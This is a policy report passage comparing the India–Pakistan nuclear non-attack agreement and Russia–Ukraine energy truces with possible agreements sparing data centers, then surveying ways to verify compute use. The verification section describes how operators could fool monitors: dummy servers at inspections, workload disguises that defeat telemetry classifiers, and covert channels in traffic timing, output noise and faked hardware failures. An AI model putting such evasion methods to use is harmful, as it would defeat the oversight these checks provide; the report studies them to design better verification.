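Other agreements between the two countries have fared worse. In April 2025, India announced that it would suspend the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers they share (Arms Control Association, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). In September 2026, it accused a Pakistani warship of breaching a 1991 agreement on military exercises by colliding with an Indian warship (Hindustan Times, *India protests Pakistan warship collision*, 2026). India and Pakistan do not keep every agreement they sign, so something about nuclear facilities, or about this agreement, must explain why this one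 has fared better.

### Disputes over the lists

The governments keep the lists secret, and each has questioned whether the other's is complete. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials saying that India had left out important sites. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, reports that some analysts think each side has omitted a uranium enrichment plant. He considers it almost certain that neither country lists its nuclear weapon storage sites, because each needs to hide them from the other.

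Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not violate the agreement, since Article II does not explicitly require a list to include *all* of a country's facilities. This reading is generous, because Article II refers to "its nuclear installations and facilities" without exception, and the definition is broad enough to include a weapons store containing uranium or plutonium. But Mehmood's reading suits both governments, and neither has publicly accused the other of violating Article II.

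The agreement also leaves unclear whether it protects unlisted facilities. Article I prohibits damage to "any" nuclear facility, which suggests that it does. But a country cannot deliberately spare a site it doesn't know about, and Dalton expects weapons stores to be high on each military's list of targets. In practice, the agreement has therefore left out the sites that each side would most want to destroy in a nuclear war.

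### Whether the agreement caused the restraint

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* credits the agreement with keeping India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear facilities in May 2025. It attributes their compliance to "mutual existential fear", because an attack could spread radiation into the attacker's own territory and do irreversible damage. If that fear is strong enough, though, the two countries might have spared each other's facilities without the agreement.

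Good evidence supports this objection. India did not attack Kahuta between 1981 and 1985 either, before it had made even a verbal promise. Pakistan had threatened to retaliate, and the CIA may have warned Pakistan of a raid. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and each had about 170 warheads by 2024. Dalton regards the agreement as "merely symbolic" and thinks any stabilizing effect disappeared long ago.

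Fear of fallout explains only part of the restraint. It is a strong reason not to bomb a working power reactor, but an attack on an enrichment plant like Kahuta would spread much less radiation. Fear of retaliation discourages attacks on both kinds of site. Pakistan's threat to retaliate against Mumbai would have worked equally well if Kahuta had contained nothing radioactive.

Mehmood makes the best case that the agreement has effects of its own. He argues that armed forces presumably program the coordinates of the other side's nuclear facilities into their missiles and aircraft as places not to hit, and that commanders would need their government's permission to attack one. He also thinks the agreement has led both countries to spend less on air defenses around their nuclear sites. Much of this is inference, because war plans are secret.

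Pakistan still feared an attack in 1998, despite the agreement. Early on May 28, the day of its first nuclear tests, it summoned India's high commissioner and warned of the consequences if India struck its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by its treaty obligations, citing the 1988 agreement. Pakistan evidently did not rely on the agreement when it felt most vulnerable, but the agreement let India point to an existing promise rather than make a new one during the crisis.

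Fear of retaliation would probably have prevented a deliberate strike even without the agreement. The agreement is more likely to have helped with mistakes and false alarms, because under it each air force knows roughly where not to drop bombs and both governments have a routine message to send when they are barely speaking. This benefit is modest, but the agreement takes very little effort to keep.

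### Proposals to extend it

India has twice proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets, which would presumably have included large data centers. Pakistan responded to the first proposal, in January 1994, by saying that a written promise was not enough. It asked India to move its troops away from positions opposite Pakistan's main cities and to withdraw its long-range artillery, missiles and deep-strike aircraft. India did not accept. Pakistan rejected the idea again when India revived it in October 1998.

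Pakistan's reasons were mainly military. Its economy is about a tenth the size of India's, its conventional forces are weaker, and many of its cities and industrial areas lie near the border. It relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation, possibly against Indian cities and industry, to deter an invasion. If both countries had agreed not to attack those targets, Pakistan would have lost part of its deterrent without any reduction in India's conventional advantage.

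Iran is in a similar position in the Gulf. It cannot match American and Israeli air power, so it threatens data centers, cables and oil facilities. An agreement that banned attacks on those targets without limiting air strikes on Iran would look as one-sided to its government as India's proposal did to Pakistan's.

In 2017, Dalton suggested a smaller extension that would cover large dams. He counted 5,102 in India and 163 in Pakistan, so he proposed that each country list an equal number, perhaps the 50 or 75 whose failure would do the most harm. The two governments would also warn each other of terrorist threats to the listed sites. They have not adopted the idea. Akhtar and Neog caution that widening the agreement could make it too cumbersome to use or too broad to enforce, and might endanger the part that works.

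Mehmood proposes keeping the agreement's text unchanged and adding a joint commission to discuss how to interpret it. India and Pakistan recognized the need for a consultative body in a 1999 memorandum but have never created one.

African states have copied the basic promise more successfully. The Treaty of Pelindaba, adopted in 1996 to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa, also bans armed attacks on nuclear installations in the region. It shows that a larger group can accept a short, unconditional ban, but no two of its parties are nuclear-armed enemies, so the ban has not been tested between such states. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, sees value in such arrangements but warns in NDTV's *Explained* that other regions cannot simply adopt the Indian and Pakistani model, because their security concerns differ.

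### How data centers compare

India had 22 operating power reactors in 2024 and Pakistan had six. Even with research reactors and fuel plants, a yearly list is short and changes slowly. There are far more data centers, and a company can build a very large one in under two years. A treaty would have to be limited to a small selection, such as the largest AI campuses or the sites that support hospitals and payment systems. Dalton's idea of equal lists would help two countries with very different numbers of data centers, but each government would have to choose which of its companies to leave unprotected.

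A list of buildings can also become outdated without any construction, because a cloud company can move a hospital's software, unlike a reactor, to another site in minutes. The parties could update the list whenever an essential service moved, as Article II requires when a nuclear facility changes, or the company could promise to keep that service at listed sites.

#### Ownership and location

Government bodies run the nuclear facilities in India and Pakistan, so each government knows what it has and can decide what to declare. For data centers, a government would have to collect this information from private companies, whose contracts with customers may be secret. It would also need the power to make those companies comply with any conditions.

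Article I protects facilities "in the other country", whoever owns them. If Iran and the UAE had signed the same wording for data centers, it would have covered Amazon's data centers in the UAE, but not a site in a third country, such as the Luxembourg data center that holds Estonia's government records.

#### Each side's vulnerability

India and Pakistan were unequal in 1988, but each had nuclear facilities that the other could reach, so both gave up a similar option under the agreement. Russia and Ukraine are the closest parallel today, since each has hit the other's data centers and still has others to lose. Ukraine may be less exposed than it looks, because its government bodies have copied important records to servers abroad.

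Iran and the Gulf states fit this precedent poorly because the UAE cannot promise Iran protection from the United States and Israel. The United States and China each have large AI data centers and the means to damage the other's. But an agreement between them would be difficult because some strategists want the data centers to stay vulnerable, so that the threat of attack can deter a race to superintelligence.

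#### The consequences of a strike

A destroyed data center, unlike a damaged reactor, does not endanger the attacker's own population, so an agreement on data centers would depend almost entirely on fear of retaliation. That fear is also weaker, because a government can survive losing several data centers, as Russia has, and may decide that hitting the enemy's is worth it. The attacks of September and October 2026 show that two countries can exchange such strikes without either one ending the war or starting a nuclear war.

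During a war, a country can also give up more by sparing a data center than by sparing a nuclear facility. In May 2025 India would have gained little by attacking an enrichment plant, because uranium that Pakistan enriched that week could not have affected a four-day conflict. A data center that selects targets for missiles can affect the fighting within an hour. An unconditional ban like Article I would protect even that data center, and an army under fire would be strongly tempted to violate the ban. The parties could reduce that temptation by keeping military workloads out of listed sites, but they would then need the kind of checks that India refused to risk in 1988.

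#### Whether a list would help the attacker

India and Pakistan protect themselves by giving each other only approximate locations for their nuclear facilities. The only public lists, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that this rounding, together with deliberate imprecision, places each site somewhere within a circle 3 to 6 kilometers in radius. The larger circle covers about 113 square kilometers, which is too large to bomb but small enough to avoid. For some sensitive sites, the governments give only the position of a nearby town.

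For data centers in cities, the list would need exact addresses. A circle that size around an office building in Kyiv would contain thousands of other buildings, some of them lawful military targets, and Russia would not agree to spare them all.

Listing the exact addresses of the largest AI campuses would reveal almost nothing, because anyone can find them in satellite images. Listing small sites that an enemy might not otherwise have noticed is more dangerous, especially if the list identifies the hospitals or banks that depend on them. A government that expected the other side to cheat would leave those sites off, much as India and Pakistan appear to do with their weapons stores. The list could then omit the data centers that civilians most need protected.

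## Truces that spare infrastructure during a war

India and Pakistan concluded their agreement in peacetime, but Russia and Ukraine have tried to spare each other's energy sites during a war. US President Donald Trump has announced four such truces since March 2025, and the longest lasted a month. A 1996 understanding between Israel and Lebanon, which barred attacks on civilians, lasted about four years despite serious breaches.

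### The March 2025 moratorium

On March 18, 2025, Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by phone that Russia would halt attacks on energy infrastructure for 30 days. Trump had wanted a full ceasefire. The Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* called the narrower promise "a very calculated concession" and argued that the timing favored Russia, since winter, when blackouts hurt Ukrainians most, was ending.

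The two governments described the promise differently. The White House announced a ceasefire on "energy and infrastructure", which could have included data centers, while the Kremlin referred only to energy infrastructure. A week later the Kremlin published a list that it said it had agreed with the United States. The list covered refineries, pipelines, fuel storage, power stations, substations, transformers and hydroelectric dams. It did not include data centers, though it did cover any substations that fed them.

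Ukraine accepted the pause in separate talks with the United States, and Russia and Ukraine never signed a common text. They did not agree on when the pause had begun. Nobody monitored it, so each side published its own accusations and complained to Washington. On April 18 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the month was over, and the two sides did not renew the truce.

### The pause in early 2026

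During a severe cold spell in January 2026, Trump asked Putin to stop hitting Ukraine's energy system. The pause began on January 30, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Energy truce was tactical move* (2026). Trump had proposed a week, but Peskov said Russia had agreed to stop only until February 1. On the night of February 3, Russia launched a massive attack on energy sites that left many Ukrainians without heating. FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks* (2026) notes that Trump had told reporters about Putin's promise only hours earlier. Zelensky accused Russia of violating the truce. Trump said it had not, and nobody could show who was right because the truce had no published text.

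Russia may not have held back at all. PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* notes that Russia usually follows a mass attack with five or six days of lighter drone strikes, so the days of the truce might have looked much the same without one. Ukraine also had a major blackout during the pause because its damaged grid broke down. An outage during a truce therefore does not prove that an attack took place, and neither would the failure of a data center.

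### The announcements of September and October 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump announced, without giving details, that Russia and Ukraine had agreed not to hit each other's energy facilities. The day before, he had criticized Ukraine for striking Russian oil refineries, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*. Zelensky said Ukraine would comply if Russia did, but no truce followed.

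That week, Radio Svoboda's *Енергетичне перемир’я* (2026) reported that refinery strikes had by then become Ukraine's main means of pressure on Moscow, and that Ukraine wanted guarantees before giving them up. At the end of the month, Trump privately doubted that Putin would agree to a truce before winter, according to *Trump's push for a Ukraine energy truce runs into a Putin problem* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026).

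Trump tried again on October 11 with a brief social media post that declared an energy ceasefire in force immediately and added, "Do not break it!" (AsiaOne, *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'*, 2026). The post did not define energy infrastructure, name a monitor or set an end date. Ravid's *Trump bears down on Zelensky as Russia keeps up attacks on Ukraine* (2026) describes Trump as "trying to will an agreement into existence".

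Ukraine seems to have complied briefly. Zelensky said the armed forces had received their orders. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Refinery Strikes Pause After Trump Ceasefire Announcement* (2026) found no reports of new refinery strikes that night, although Russia said it had intercepted 151 Ukrainian drones. Zelensky said the pause lasted two days, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine halted strikes on Russian oil refineries for two days* (2026).

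One Ukrainian account conflicts with this. On October 12, Коцюруба (2026) wrote in *кремль відкинув 60-денне перемир'я, Україна б'є по дата-центрах рф* that Ukraine was still striking refineries, though he may have meant attacks from before the announcement. Two days later Russia accused Ukraine of attacking two refineries but offered no public evidence, and Ukraine denied the accusation.

Russia never publicly accepted the October ceasefire. Its forces hit a power plant in Kharkiv later on the evening of Trump's post. The Kremlin said talks were continuing, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War concluded that Russia had rejected the ceasefire to keep up the pressure before winter, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026)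 reported.

On the night of October 13, Russian missiles and drones significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). Culverwell (2026) reported in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* that an attack on November 3 was the biggest on Ukraine's energy system in 2026.

The strikes were continuing on December 6, when Zelensky warned that Russia was preparing more to cause a blackout (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy warns Russia is preparing new strikes to plunge Ukraine into blackout* (2026)). The October ceasefire has no official end because the two governments never published terms that could expire, but Russia is plainly not observing it.

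### Whether attacks moved to data centers

A truce that protects one kind of target lets the attacker save its missiles and drones or use them on other targets. ISW thinks Russia did both in early 2026, stockpiling missiles for the February 3 attack while it kept striking logistics and other infrastructure. An agreement that protected only data centers could likewise lead to more attacks on the cables and power lines that serve them.

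It is less clear that the energy truces pushed either side toward data centers. Jurisic (2026) observed in *Nova ukrajinska duboka meta* on October 14 that Ukraine's long-range campaign was moving toward data centers, which use huge amounts of energy but are not formally refineries or power stations. Hitting data centers would have let Ukraine keep hurting the Russian economy without openly defying Trump.

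That explanation does not fit the dates well, because the campaign began three days before Trump's announcement. Ukraine struck Yandex data centers on October 8, 9 and 11, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). It then hit Sberbank's site on October 14, Yandex's Vladimir site again on October 16, and a data center serving the social network VKontakte on October 18. There were three reported attacks in the four days up to the announcement and three in the seven days after it. None of the six fell on October 12 or 13, the two days when Zelensky said Ukraine was sparing refineries.

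Russia's attacks on data centers increased in mid-September, close to the date of Trump's first truce announcement that autumn. But Russia had not accepted that truce, so it did not need a substitute for energy targets. Both governments gave other reasons for their attacks. According to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026), Russia said the sites in Kyiv served Ukraine's armed forces, and Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind. Zelensky's explanation fits the order of events, since Russia struck first. Testing whether a truce on energy targets shifts attacks to data centers would require a dated record of attacks on every kind of target, before and during a truce that both sides kept.

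Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have proposed adding data centers to an energy truce. On October 11, Zelensky offered to stop striking refineries if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system.

### The 1996 Israel–Lebanon understanding

In April 1996 Israel carried out a 16-day offensive in southern Lebanon to stop the armed group Hezbollah from firing rockets into northern Israel. The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, ended it with a week of shuttle diplomacy and a short written text.

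Under the terms in ECF's *Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire Understanding*, armed groups in Lebanon would not attack Israel with rockets or any other weapon, and Israel and its local allies would not fire at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. Neither side would launch attacks from populated areas or from "industrial and electrical installations". Both kept the right of self-defense.

The understanding did not stop the war. Israel still occupied a strip of southern Lebanon that it called a security zone, and JTA's *IDF chief claims Hezbollah violates terms of cease fire* notes that fighting could continue there. *The Practice and Case Law of Israel* (1998) argues that "ceasefire" is the wrong word because the text only regulated how the two sides fought. Apparently nobody signed it, but the governments announced it at the same hour.

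#### How the monitors handled complaints

The United States, France, Syria, Lebanon and Israel formed a Monitoring Group. Hezbollah had no seat, but Syria had influence over Hezbollah. The five governments took until July to agree on the group's rules.

A government had 24 hours after an incident to complain. The chair then passed the complaint to the other members and called a meeting at the UN peacekeepers' headquarters in Naqoura, in southern Lebanon. Delegates heard both accounts and could arrange a mission to inspect the site. Their report named a violator only if all five governments agreed, and its conclusions were not binding.

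Israel and Lebanon could each, in effect, block a finding against itself, so some reports were mild. In January 1998, Israel complained that a shell fired by a Lebanese group had scattered shrapnel in the Israeli settlement of Zar'it. The Lebanese delegate said he had no confirmation of any shelling. In its statement, the monitoring group gave both accounts and urged combatants to take more care. It could be firmer when both sides were at fault. In July 1997, for example, it warned Israel and Hezbollah against further violations (JTA's *Lebanon Monitoring Group Cites Israel and Hezbollah* (1997)). The monitoring group met about 50 times in its first two years, and every session except the first, which was procedural, produced an agreed report.

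The group also gave the two sides a quick way to talk. In December 1999 Israeli shells hit a Lebanese school by mistake. *Lebanon's Force for Good* (Waldman, 2006) credits phone calls through the group with keeping Hezbollah from retaliating against Israeli civilians. Waldman was arguing for the group's revival and had interviewed its delegates, so his account may be generous. Russia and Ukraine had no such channel for explaining a mistake before the other side responded.

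#### How it broke down

In early 2000, Hezbollah killed five Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, where the understanding allowed fighting. On February 7, Israel bombed Hezbollah bases and three power stations. The raids wounded 18 civilians and left much of Lebanon without electricity, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies (2000). Amnesty International reported at the time that Israeli minister Haim Ramon said the next day that Israel was no longer willing to abide by the understanding.

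Israel bombed two more power stations on May 5, the third such attack within a year, according to MEES's *Israel Bombs Lebanese Power Stations Yet Again* (2000). Human Rights Watch (2000) found that both Israel and Hezbollah were violating the understanding. Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon later that month.

Israel had responded to attacks that the understanding permitted by hitting targets that the understanding protected. A truce over data centers could fail in the same way, because a government that is losing soldiers or refineries may strike its enemy's data centers even if the enemy has spared its own. Iran's claimed July strike on Amazon fits that pattern, since it was a reply to the bombing of a nuclear site.

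### What made these truces work or fail

| Truce | Public terms | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | List of energy sites published by the Kremlin | None | Lapsed after a month of mutual accusations |
| January 2026 | None | None | Mass attack on February 3 |
| September 2026 | None | None | Never took effect |
| October 2026 | None | None | Ukraine paused for about two days, Russia did not |
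| Israel–Lebanon, 1996 | Four rules, unsigned | Five governments | About four years, with serious breaches |

One success and four failures cannot show which feature mattered most. The war in southern Lebanon was also much smaller, and both sides could keep fighting soldiers without attacking cities.

Written terms help, but agreeing on the same text seems to matter more than signing it. Israel and Lebanon worked from a shared text without signing anything. Russia and Ukraine had no common text in March 2025, and the Kremlin's detailed list did not prevent disputes about who had broken the truce.

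A precise list would still have helped in Lebanon, because the 1996 text barred fighters from launching attacks from electrical installations but did not name power stations as protected. Before the October announcement, Atalan (2026) argued in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that a deal could hold only with a narrow list of targets, independent satellite checks, and graduated responses to violations. Graduated responses would let a government answer a single stray drone without abandoning the truce.

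A truce's value to each side can change with the season. Russia gave up little with a pause in March, but a pause in October would have denied it the chance to damage Ukraine's grid before the cold arrived. Russia refused repeated Ukrainian proposals to spare energy sites, according to an unnamed source in The Jerusalem Post (*Russia refused repeated Ukrainian proposals to halt attacks on energy sites*).

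Russia may have more to lose than Ukraine from attacks on data centers. Ukraine already keeps copies of important records abroad, while Fortune reports that Russia requires companies to store data inside the country and lacks the air defenses to cover its territory. A truce limited to data centers might therefore appeal more to Moscow than to Kyiv. Ukraine could offer to spare Russian data centers in return for an end to attacks on its power grid.

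Outside pressure works only if it reaches both sides. In 1996 the United States could press Israel, and Syria could press Hezbollah. In October 2026, a day after striking a deal to buy diesel from Russia, Trump publicly blamed Zelensky for high diesel prices and suggested that Ukraine needed a new president. Ukraine paused its refinery strikes, but Russia, under less visible pressure, kept bombing. The United States is at war with Iran, so a truce over data centers in the Gulf would need a different mediator that both governments had reason to listen to.

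## How compliance could be verified

None of the four energy truces between Russia and Ukraine had a monitor, so each government could accuse the other without proof. The parties to an agreement on data centers would need to establish who carried out an attack and whether a protected site was being used for military work. If protection also depended on limits on AI, they would have to count the site's chips and check what the chips were computing. Researchers published a lot about tracking chips in 2026, because export controls and proposed AI treaties both depend on it. They have paid much less attention to detecting military use, which matters more for the data centers that hospitals and banks rely on.

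### Who carried out an attack

A missile or drone strike on a data center is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the damage, customers report the outage, and investigators can often identify the weapon from its fragments. The attacker may also announce the strike, as Iran did in March, but an announcement doesn't prove that a strike happened. For example, nobody confirmed the IRGC's claim in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain. A monitor would sometimes have to establish that a strike had not happened, which would require access to the building.

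Identifying who launched a weapon can be harder than identifying the weapon. Russia builds its own versions of Iran's Shahed drones, so a fragment may reveal the design but not who used it. The IAEA had inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant but named no attacker after the fatal drone strike there in November. Intent is even harder to establish, as the dispute over what hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills shows.

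Investigators usually need longer to attribute a cyberattack than a physical one. Attackers can work through hijacked computers in other countries, and governments often rely on intelligence they do not want to publish. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers around the world, and the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia about eight months later. The energy truce of March 2025 was supposed to last 30 days, so it would have ended long before such an investigation did.

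Sabotage and power cuts are ambiguous in another way, because an accident can have the same effect, as Ukraine's blackout during the pause in early 2026 showed. Even obvious sabotage can go unattributed. After explosions broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in September 2022, Sweden and Denmark investigated for more than a year, then closed their cases without publicly naming a culprit.

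An agreement could make attribution easier by specifying what evidence operators should keep. Power and network logs would show whether the servers lost electricity before they stopped responding, which would help distinguish a grid failure from a hack. A joint team could inspect the site, as the Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group could, and report what had hit it and which services had failed. The team should be free to publish those facts even when its members cannot agree on whom to blame.

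### Satellite images and electricity use

Satellite images and electricity records are most useful for finding large data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well these methods work as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 accelerators as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its building may cover only about 2,000 square meters, and very few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 accelerators look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 accelerators fit in a 12-meter container.

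One program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed every smaller one. Heavy, constant demand in electricity records suggests a data center, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators could escape detection if its operator tried to hide it.

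In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 methods of monitoring and control. Ansari rated power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large computing sites, but found no published study of how often it would misclassify other work as AI training.

Under a simple promise not to attack, hidden sites are a minor problem because governments have a reason to declare the data centers they want protected. It is harder to find out what a declared site is doing, and a worked example shows why electricity readings help little with this.

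Suppose a campus supplies 100 megawatts to its accelerators, and each one needs 1.4 kilowatts, roughly the figure for the Nvidia NVL72 racks described earlier. The campus can run about 71,000 accelerators. If an army rents 500 of them, about seven racks, to select targets for its missiles, those 500 use 0.7 megawatts, or 0.7% of the load. At one kilowatt each, closer to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the H100, the campus could run 100,000 accelerators and the army's share would be 0.5%.

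Ordinary changes in demand would probably hide such a small difference in electricity use. There might be no difference at all if the army took over accelerators that another customer had been using at the same power. A meter on every rack would measure how much electricity the army's racks used, but not what the army used them for.

### Chip registers and location checks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that members list the serial numbers of the chips at each declared site and how the chips are connected. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken chips as working until monitors certified that they had been destroyed. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

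New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the others but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper on enforcing American export controls, describes two methods that could be used to check a register. One uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it could be. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that identifies them. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time is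 at most about 100 kilometers from the server.

Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier research, gives a figure of less than $1 million over several years. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center.

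An operator could cheat by adding a delay, which would make a chip's location less certain. It could also use an unusually fast private connection to make a distant chip seem closer than it is, or hack the servers that do the timing. The timing method does not work for chips stored in a warehouse. Ansari considers it achievable in the near term without new hardware.

The other method is to ask for a particular chip back. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy or trade office, where staff would check that it was genuine. Data centers already remove faulty chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. Countries at war with each other would need a neutral country to receive the chips.

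Both methods can show that chips are at their registered locations, but not who is using them, since an army can rent them from another continent.

### Inspecting sites and customer records

Inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers and follow cables. States could begin such visits now, but the visits take a lot of work and inspectors can be deceived. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials and confirm that the machines work.

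Video inspections cost less than in-person ones. An employee walks through the building with a camera while the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as to show a particular rack or a handwritten code. AI can now generate fake video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that cryptographically sign their footage. They also suggest placing each fixed camera in view of another.

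The provider's accounts may reveal more than an inspection of the racks, which cannot show what a program does. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking who owns each customer, whether its stated use fits its business, and how much computing it has bought. Such an audit could uncover the military work in the example, because running 500 accelerators for 30 days would add 360,000 accelerator-hours to a customer's bill.

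Comparing a customer's stated use of computing power with its line of business may not reveal military use. An army could rent the computing power through a front company, or through a contractor that also does civilian work. An aerospace company, for example, might use one account to design both airliners and missiles. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low and that of audits of computing use as medium. Both ratings are their own judgments and are not based on tests.

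Surprise inspections are poorly suited to detecting military software. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and could face at most 20 inspections a year. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search departing vehicles. That would make it difficult to remove thousands of chips, but an army could stop its targeting software and delete it in minutes. To detect military use, inspectors would need records that the operator could not change.

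### Records of what the chips are doing

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of AI and other software on nine kinds of GPU. Their classifier distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the model or its data. They then developed 20 families of disguises and tested the classifier on each after training it on the others. Against the hardest disguises, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

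These results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. Current chips do not guarantee this, because the owner controls the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable partly because the chip's power use changes when it updates the model.

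Of the four disguises tested, the most effective one mixed small training updates with long periods of inference. A classifier that had not seen this trick caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule to look for the brief dip in power during an update. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The method is promising for enforcing limits on training, but it was tested on only one GPU, and inspectors would have to attach a sensor to every chip they wanted to monitor.

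Neither experiment tested whether military work could be detected. Such work probably has no distinctive pattern, because a model that finds tanks in photographs and one that sorts holiday pictures are both running inference.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms on a large campus. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of non-training runs as training. If a detector of military work had the same error rate, it would wrongly flag more than 2,000 of the 71,000 accelerators in the example, about four for each of the 500 that the army was using. Repeated checks would remove random errors, but a civilian program that resembled a military one would keep triggering false alarms.

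The main obstacle, though, is reliably recognizing military work, not the size of the campus. If inspectors could do that, they could check about 430 accelerators at random and have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the army's.

Future chips could keep more trustworthy records. Some current chips have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about which software ran. Ansari thinks both this technology and tamper-resistant meters, which would count a chip's calculations, still need research before governments could rely on them to monitor AI work. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least ready.

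A simpler way to restrict training is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips need to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so the draft superintelligence agreement lets inspectors limit the connections. But slow cables would not stop an army from using a trained model to select targets.

### Fingerprinting network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves an AI data center without letting the inspector read it. A device on every outside connection would calculate a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspector would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data.

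Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to send the matching inputs and outputs to a separate secure facility, which would rerun the work. If the new output produced the same hash, the operator's record would be accurate. With 3,200 random checks, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand.

The inspector and the operator would not have to trust the same processor, because simple optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals it needed to check the device. The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the technical labels attached to each packet of data. The device would therefore send packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the labels with random numbers that both sides had helped generate.

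Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while their example site, with 100,000 GPUs, would send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. They expect specialized hardware to be fast enough, since similar equipment already handles very fast connections. In the worst case, the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year and the inspector 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

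The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. A rerun may not reproduce every answer exactly, so the inspector has to allow small differences, and the operator can hide information in them. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, the operator could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think that newer software, which gives identical results each time, could greatly reduce the leak. The operator could also send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

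A thousand bits a day is too little to steal a large model, but it could be enough for choosing targets. About 43 bits can specify any ten-meter square on Earth, so the faked failures could carry the positions of more than 20 targets a day. The device would not block hidden messages into the site, so an army could send it the images to analyze. The army would still have to hide the computing, which further monitoring inside the building might reveal.

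A matching hash shows only that the operator has recorded its work honestly. Someone else would have to decide whether that work was military, a question Cankaya and colleagues leave outside their design.

| Method | Main use | Could it reveal military work? | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Finding large sites | No | Usable now |
| Chip register and location checks | Tracking chips | No | Near term |
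| Site inspection | Counting chips | Rarely | Usable now |
| Customer and billing audits | Finding out who rents computing | Yes, unless the army uses a front company | Partly in use |
| Power and temperature readings | Detecting AI training | No | Tested, but not yet secure against a hostile owner |
| Signed records from chips | Confirming which software ran | Only if states agree on permitted software | Years away for large sites |
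| Traffic fingerprints | Checking the operator's records | Only if someone also reviews the declared work | Not yet built |

### Secrecy and yes-or-no answers

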